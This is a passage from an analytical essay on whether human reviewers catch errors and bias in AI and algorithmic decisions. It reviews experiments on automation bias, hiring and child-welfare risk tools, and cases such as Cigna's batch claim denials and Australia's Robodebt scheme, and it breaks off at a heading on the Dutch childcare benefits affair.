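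Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice a reliable system breaking down. They recruited 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's advice, and told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the image of the sound wave on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as another sign that something had gone wrong.

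The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time, so they must have overturned more than 9% of its correct answers even if they never fixed its one mistake. In the last block all the advice was wrong, so the 58% is the share of wrong outputs that they rejected. That was far better than the AI's score of zero, but worse than participants did without advice.

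After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. The system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases, so these results should worry anyone who relies on front-line users to report malfunctions.

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think before they see the AI's answer. Half the participants listened to each recording and classified it before seeing the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the advice from the start. Schlicker and colleagues expected the people who answered first to be better at rejecting bad advice, but in the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for the others.

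Forming a view first did not help participants, because they gave it up. They could still judge the sounds, since their unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they replaced too many correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. They had also become less confident in their unaided answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. This explanation is plausible but tentative. It rests partly on confidence falling sooner than trust in the AI, but by the last block, participants' confidence after seeing the advice had fallen by almost the same amount as their trust (0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales).

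The study has some limits. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience did not affect the results. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order. The mismatched images make it impossible to separate the effects of bad advice and confusion in the last block. Real malfunctions may also be more gradual or affect only some patients, and would then probably be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers, who can track a system's results across many patients, may be better placed than the treating physician to detect a malfunction.

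### What hundreds of experiments found

The heart-sound study is small, but its first block fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the pooled results are the natural benchmark for human review.

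On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses appeared in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers of a hiring tool do. Tasks where people created something, such as text or images, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that tested several tasks with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right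 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, reviewers help most on tasks that people already do better than the AI, which are the tasks an employer has least reason to give to an AI.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. The margins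 of error overlap with those from 2024, so this doesn't show that the problem has grown, but it persists with newer AI. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors by the agents may remain.

Results varied widely between experiments, and these averages do not show that employers should remove their reviewers. The averages measure performance on the task the researchers set, usually accuracy, and give a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight if the original study did. An employer may also have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved. In that case the relevant comparison may be with people working alone, and the results of that comparison are good.

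*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more optimistic results. People who worked with AI interactively did 16 to 24 percentage points better than they did alone. Because the comparison is with people alone, most of this improvement is compatible with both meta-analyses. But people also gained from a model that scored below the typical person, and on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not merely copying its answers. In a second dataset, where the AI simply gave its advice, people gained nothing when it was wrong. Those are the cases that matter in reviewing a hiring tool, and the reviewer usually gets advice in this one-way form.

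### Explanations, confidence displays, forcing and training

A common proposal is to have the system explain its output so that the reviewer can see when the reasoning is bad. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, they found larger gains over people alone in experiments with explanations, but they did not establish that the explanations caused them.

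*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 2024 data and offers a possible reason for the disappointing result. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. When participants received explanations without feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants received both, the pair performed 0.30 better, although that estimate is imprecise and the true difference could be zero.

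None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have another cause. Feedback could still explain it, though, if people need to learn which explanations to believe. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy whether the AI was right. Recruiters rarely get such feedback on the people they reject, so an explanation from a hiring tool may do little except make the recommendation more persuasive. Feedback may not be enough, however, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

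Findings conflict on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. This supports asking reviewers to judge first, but the heart-sound study found no benefit from doing so. Perhaps answering first reduces the influence of the advice but does not protect someone who believes the machine is almost always right. The effect in health care more generally is no clearer. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

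Another option, which researchers call hypothesis-driven support, is for the AI to help the reviewer weigh the possible answers without recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that ordinary recommendations change how much evidence people require before they decide, while hypothesis-driven support leaves that threshold about the same as it is without AI. Such a shift may not show up in accuracy figures alone. The hiring tool could show the reviewer the evidence that an applicant does or doesn't meet each requirement, with no overall verdict. Reviews would then take longer, which would reduce the savings the employer bought the tool for.

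Training has a mixed record at best. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which some physicians received error-free AI advice and others received advice with mistakes. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the 44 participants had each completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors, and that the faulty advice was wrong in three of six cases. Sánchez confirms that the mistakes still misled them, so training does not make physicians immune. AI-Rx concludes that better education is not the solution, but the trial can't show this because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done worse.

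Changing how reviewers record their judgements looks more promising. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled blood cells on a commercial platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. When participants gave yes-or-no answers and the researchers pooled nine answers per image, the group missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. The researchers corrected these estimates for each person's tendency to guess too low or too high, averaged nine estimates per image and corrected the average again. The miss rate fell to about 9%, and only about 3% of healthy cells were wrongly labelled cancerous. The correction requires cases with known answers, and nine reviewers per case would be far too expensive for most employers.

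Epping and colleagues also varied how many of the practice cases with feedback were cancerous. When half were, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. This makes reviewers more willing to flag a cell as cancerous without improving their ability to tell cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones, so it is useful mainly where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

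Reviewers may also need to check more selectively. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI handled badly. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches but did not measure whether the approaches helped them catch more errors.

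### Reviews that improved the result

Human review of AI advice sometimes works. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists assessed 504 videos of bowel growths, with and without AI. They followed the AI's advice more when it was right than when it was wrong, and doctors using the AI outperformed both doctors alone and the AI alone. They appear to have weighed their own reliability against the AI's in each case, which is what a reviewer needs to do.

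*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) instead tested an AI that helps people check documents. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side by default, but someone should first check that the claim is valid. Reviewers who used an assistant that cited the relevant passages were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. On one of the main measures, their rates of correctly rejecting invalid cases and correctly accepting valid ones were each nine percentage points higher. In the formula, this is like raising h and lowering f at the same time, which changing the criterion cannot do. The citations probably helped because reviewers can check a quoted passage in seconds, whereas a bare score gives them nothing to check.

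The strongest evidence from real use comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not give false alarms to a larger share of healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the radiologists.

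## What reviewers do with the power to override

A reviewer who removes errors does not necessarily make decisions fairer. The hiring tool in the earlier example recommended interviews for 20% of the men and 12% of the women. Suppose the reviewer overturns 52 of its 832 rejections and leaves everything else alone. The gap between men and women then depends on whose rejections they overturn:

| Rejections overturned | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Gap |
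|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 of 600 (20%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 8 points |
| 30 men, 22 women | 150 (25%) | 70 (17.5%) | 7.5 points |
| 42 men, 10 women | 162 (27%) | 58 (14.5%) | 12.5 points |
| 12 men, 40 women | 132 (22%) | 88 (22%) | 0 |

The reviewer in the second row is even-handed, overturning one in 16 rejections in each group, but this leaves almost the whole gap in place. To close it, a reviewer has to counteract the tool's bias, and one who shares the bias widens the gap. All three reviewers override the tool equally often, so an employer can't tell from the number of overrides which kind of reviewer it has.

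### Early evidence of selective adherence

Reviewers can end up in the third row without intending to favour men, through selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. Someone who expects men to make better engineers may accept the tool's rejection of a woman at once but double-check its rejection of a man.

Green and Chen (2019) asked people online to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score did alone. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

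Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence in the Netherlands. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a repeat of the experiment with civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the problem. If so, people can suppress selective adherence, at least for a while.

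### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The largest test with people who make such decisions for a living comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs and loans.

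The applicants were 528 members of the public in the same two countries. They added up sets of numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. For the simulated loan, they received 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how many to pay back. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict how well each applicant would do. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

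Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Their pay depended on how one of their picks had performed. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two as equally fair. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI placed one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The applicants they hired averaged about 60 correct sums in all three conditions, no better than picking at random. The generic AI's recommended applicants averaged 65 and the fair AI's 61, although these figures probably overstate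 the AI's performance, because the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants.

Participants had biases of their own. Without AI, they chose the woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The researchers' regression also implies that, when choosing between an Italian and a similar German, German participants picked the Italian about 44% of the time and Italian participants about 51%.

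The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not change the Germans' bias against Italians. Although the system left nationality out of its calculations, the people reading its advice could still take it into account.

The generic AI made participants, including Italians, less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less clear. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic AI turned a bias against men into one against women. The detailed results in their longer report describe this reversal only among male participants, and present the overall effect as a smaller bias against men. In both accounts, the AI pushed choices towards men.

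Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, and some of the AI's bias did reach the final decisions. But an employer that let the generic AI decide alone would almost certainly have hired fewer women, because the generic AI strongly favoured men and the participants, who departed from the AI's recommendations nearly half the time, did not.

The experiment gives only weak support for selective adherence. The conference paper concludes that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, and the AI's preference for men did influence men more than women. But its preference for Germans changed Italian participants' choices more than German participants' choices, the opposite of what selective adherence predicts. Participants' stated preferences also influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. The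 simplest reading is that the AI's bias and the participants' biases added together.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why professionals might let a biased recommendation stand. They saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but the interviews give some reason to doubt that reviewers will resist a system their own managers bought.

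The main weakness of the experiment is that participants had so little information. They knew six facts about each applicant and had to guess how many sums a stranger could do. Together, the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in choices made without AI. A recruiter with a full CV and some knowledge of the job might be better at recognizing when a recommendation is wrong.

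### Biased recommendations on full CVs

Participants in a second experiment did have CVs to read, and they followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. Their names and memberships of student or cultural associations signalled their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him, so every remaining shortlist had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

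Participants made their first shortlist without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had simulated. These were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and the moderate bias matched the rates that the researchers had measured in three real language models. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
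|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted the severe bias a little, perhaps because they noticed it, reducing it by only about 10 percentage points for high-status jobs and 15 for low-status ones. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs made a mostly white shortlist about 45 percentage points less likely.

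This looks like a much stronger effect than in the Joint Research Centre experiment, but the design partly explains it. The four candidates were equally good and time was short, so participants could follow the recommendation to decide quickly without making their shortlists worse. They might have resisted more if the candidates had clearly differed in quality. But real shortlisting often involves choosing between candidates who are hard to separate, and a small influence in the same direction each time adds up over hundreds of vacancies.

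The study also has limits. Participants came from an online research platform, most had little or no hiring experience, and no real job depended on their choices. The researchers discarded more than 400 shortlists because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 for analysis. Participants always made the shortlist without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change, although the neutral recommendations produced similar results.

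The researchers also tested a possible remedy by having some participants begin with an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant here to reveal unconscious links between race and status. In its news article about the study, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the University of Washington reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants took the test first, and suggests that companies could use such tests in hiring training. This overstates the evidence, because although the order of the tasks made a statistically significant difference to how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs, none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant.

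### Call workers and a faulty risk score

Field evidence from hiring is scarce. Kaya and Bogers compared gender bias in manual, automated and combined recruiting at Jobindex and concluded that human oversight is important for reducing it, but the recruiters chose when to consult the automated recommendations. The best-studied real case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate.

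When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, the tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely the child is to be placed in care or reported again. It shows the call worker a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. In other cases the worker can ignore the score.

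For more than a year, some of the tool's scores were wrong because a software fault sometimes made it read parts of a family's history as zero. The county disclosed the fault, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the score that workers saw with the score the tool should have shown. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out cases where workers had no choice.

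The call workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the cases they chose afterwards matched the risk scores more closely. They also noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they then visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of those who should have scored higher and 15% of the others. This suggests the call workers had recognised a real need for help.

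Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode the tool for 34% of all the families it marked for mandatory investigation, and for 43% of those it marked by mistake because of a software fault. They could tell the difference, but not very well. They still investigated the other 57% of the mistakenly marked families, which made their review an unreliable check on the fault.

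De-Arteaga and colleagues could not assign faulty scores at random. Even a correct score only estimates risk, so a worker who departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake. Some recalculated scores differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case changed after the call. If an investigation added to the record and raised the recalculated score, the workers would look more perceptive than they were. The researchers think these changes affected the scores less than the software fault did.

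### Did the workers reduce racial disparities?

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues used data from the same county to ask whether the workers' discretion made decisions fairer. They compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and interviewed staff about how they used the score.

The county sent corrected data to Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, who published new figures within weeks in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

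The workers therefore appear to have removed more than half of the disparity. But nobody had proposed to let the tool decide alone, so the researchers had to choose a rule for it. Their figures correspond to investigating every child with a high-risk score, which would have meant visiting far more families of both races than the workers did. The published data allow some other comparisons:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
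|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, all high-risk scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Under either rule, the tool alone produces a wider gap than the workers do, so the main finding holds. A rule that led to as many investigations as the workers made would fall between the two, and would probably also produce a wider gap. The workers deserve credit for stopping the tool from widening the gap, but the gap in actual decisions stayed close to what it was before the tool arrived.

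A narrower gap may not be fairer, because workers could be leaving some Black children in danger. The data on accuracy don't settle this. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but with the corrected data, the workers were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so judging them by those outcomes may not be fair.

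The interviews suggest how workers narrowed the gap. GroupLens' summary of the study, published under the same title (2022), describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs, and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant. The tool counts involvement with the criminal justice system towards the score. If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, a worker who disregards those records will reduce the racial gap, whether or not they are thinking about race.

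Other studies of the same tool had similar, or at least compatible, results. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool neither clearly reduced nor clearly increased racial disparities. Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues, in a study accepted for publication in 2026, found that it reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home.

### A randomised trial of a similar tool

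Allegheny County introduced its tool everywhere at once, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in another US county, described in *Better Together?*. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and the teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

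Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%, although the teams did not investigate more cases overall. This evidence is unusually good because it uses hospital records to measure harm to children, rather than measuring agreement with a score or a later decision by the same agency. Disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but these estimates were not statistically significant. Teams with the score also investigated fewer of the Black children it rated as low risk, without a detectable increase in harm to them. Only 4% of the children were Black, so this result needs confirmation elsewhere.

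The teams did not increase investigations of high-scoring children, so they did not get these results by simply following the score. Their written notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which left them more attention for things it did not cover, such as a recent change in who lived in the home. The score helped most in complicated cases.

However, the trial shows only the effect of giving people a tool. Evaluating human oversight requires comparing people who have the tool with the tool alone. Grimon and Mills could not test the score alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have performed. They found that the teams with the score probably did better, both at protecting children and at avoiding disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income families. This is plausible, but it comes from a simulation, and the 21% reduction is not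 evidence for it.

### Judges with risk scores

Judges have used risk scores for years when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, the economist Alex Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the study found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the state introduced the scores.

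One finding was that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Such scores favour release, so overriding them usually means harsher treatment. The third row of the hiring table shows the same pattern, in which the reviewer's discretion further disadvantages the group that was already worse off.

The other reason is that judges in counties with a larger white population followed the scores more often. If the scores recommend leniency, this benefits white defendants more as a group, even if no individual judge treats defendants differently by race. An employer could produce the same effect if reviewers in one office often overturned rejections, those in another rarely did, and the two offices received different kinds of applicants.

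De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had made mistakes in working out the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Like the call workers given faulty scores in Allegheny County, they noticed errors in one direction more than the other.

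The Kentucky study shows that expert discretion in a real institution can widen a gap. It compares judges before and after a change in the law, so other changes at the time could have contributed. It also does not show what would have happened if decisions had been based on the scores alone.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies conflict partly because they make different comparisons. The two hiring experiments compare people who have AI advice with people who have none, and show that a biased AI does harm. The Allegheny study of racial disparities compares people using the tool with the tool alone, and shows that the people do good. These results can both be true. An employer deciding whether to buy a biased tool needs the first comparison, while one that already has the tool and is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer needs the second.

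The reviewers also differed in what they knew. Allegheny's call workers heard the allegation and could look up the records that the tool had misread, so they had independent grounds for doubting a score. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI only facts that participants could also see. Participants could weigh those facts differently, but they had no information that the AI lacked.

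Experience is a less convincing explanation. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later will be as good at questioning it. But 44% of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment had more than five years in their field, and they did no better than chance. In the CV experiment, hiring experience made no detectable difference to how far participants followed a biased AI. Experience probably helps only if people have received feedback at work on the kind of judgement the review requires.

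Authority matters too, but a formal right to override is not enough. Call workers needed a supervisor's permission to dismiss a "mandatory" case and still dismissed about a third of them, which suggests that supervisors were willing to give permission. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could choose whomever they liked, but those interviewed were reluctant to go against their employers' guidelines in their actual jobs.

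Judges, however, have case files, long experience and more authority than almost any other reviewer, and in Kentucky their overrides still widened the racial gap. They seem to differ from the call workers in the direction of their disagreement with the score. The call worker who disregarded old criminal records was correcting for something that probably raised Black families' scores, while the judges overrode lenient scores more often when the defendant was Black. Information and authority make a reviewer's overrides more effective, but whether that helps or hurts the disadvantaged group depends on what the reviewer wants to change.

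An employer can't easily find out how reviewers use their power to override by asking them. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, 51% of participants said they preferred male applicants, yet those who made their choices without AI chose women more often than men. How much participants said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they had followed it. The employer would learn more from a record of whose rejections each reviewer overturns and whose they leave in place.

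## When approval becomes a formality

The call workers in Allegheny County could look up a family's records, and their supervisors often let them go against the score. Many reviewers have neither advantage. Whether a review can change anything depends largely on conditions the organisation controls: how long reviewers have for each case, whether they have information the system didn't use, whether they may reject its output, and what consequences they face if they do.

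### Time, information and authority

Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases, or 3,600 minutes in total. If the system produces 2,400 cases a day, each case gets 90 seconds. If reading a file properly takes 12 minutes, the reviewers can read 300 files a day, one in eight, or skim all of them. A manager who has to show that a person approved every decision will probably have them skim.

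Refusals make the shortage of time worse. Suppose that approving a case takes one click but refusing it takes 15 minutes, because the reviewer must write down reasons and find a supervisor to sign them. A reviewer with 240 cases a day who refuses one in 20 spends three hours on the 12 refusals, which leaves about 47 seconds for each of the others. A colleague who refuses nothing has 90 seconds for each case, so refusals can become rare even if nobody forbids them.

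In the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that doctors at the US health insurer denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx checked whether each test or procedure was on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis and passed the mismatches to doctors, who signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

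Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine services, that the software does simple matching and is not AI, and that the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Patients whose claims are denied may still get a bill, though. The published figures don't show how many denials were wrong, and with a good list, most could be correct. But if the figures are right, the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's result. Policyholders sued Cigna over the practice in 2023.

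More time would not help a reviewer who can see only the system's score or cannot change the result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes how Australia now calculates support packages for older people. A human assessor examines each person and enters the data. A program then works out the package, which nobody reviews and the assessor cannot override.

### Robodebt

The royal commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people of them, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The European Data Protection Supervisor's account, in which staff approved debt notices without checking them properly, therefore overstates the staff's role in many of the notices.

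According to the commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Department of Human Services had for years before Robodebt compared the income that welfare recipients declared with tax records, and selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required employers to provide pay details. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

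Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference themselves, online, for periods up to five years earlier. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no earnings, and the department would demand some of the benefits back. The law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove a debt.

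From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

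The department had good reason to expect errors. An Attorney-General's Department summary of the commission's report describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. The figure counts differences of any size, so it does not show how large they were.

Estimates of how many people robodebt harmed depend on who is counted. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by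 suicide after the department raised debts against them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it.

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summarised the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That could have helped in individual cases, where an officer with the old powers could have asked for payslips and established that a person owed nothing. It is less clear that it would have stopped the scheme, because people handled some of the cases and the unlawful debts continued.

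In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version of the programme, which also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. In early 2017, after heavy criticism, the responsible minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. However carefully staff applied the rule, the resulting debts were still unlawful because the rule itself was unlawful. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after the change.

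The Administrative Appeals Tribunal is an even better test, because its members were independent of the department, heard the recipient's side and had the legal power to set a debt aside. They overturned a number of averaged debts in 2016 and 2017, and in a decision of 8 March 2017 one member concluded that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt and was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed the policy. Each decision bound it only in that case, so it could accept the loss and keep sending letters to everyone else.

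Government staff had also noticed the problem. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, and emailed the head of her department in January 2017. The commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes submissions in which other frontline staff said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. According to SBS, an inquiry report blamed intimidating senior leaders for a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks.

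Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, places major responsibility for the illegality on the heads of the legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders. This seems right. They, ministers and the courts had the power to stop the scheme, which ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

Proper checking could still have limited the damage by slowing the scheme down. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments. At the earlier rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to check them, and the government's expected savings depended on avoiding that work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and for managers to review and respond to it. That would have been more useful to Taylor than a button for overriding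 individual debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

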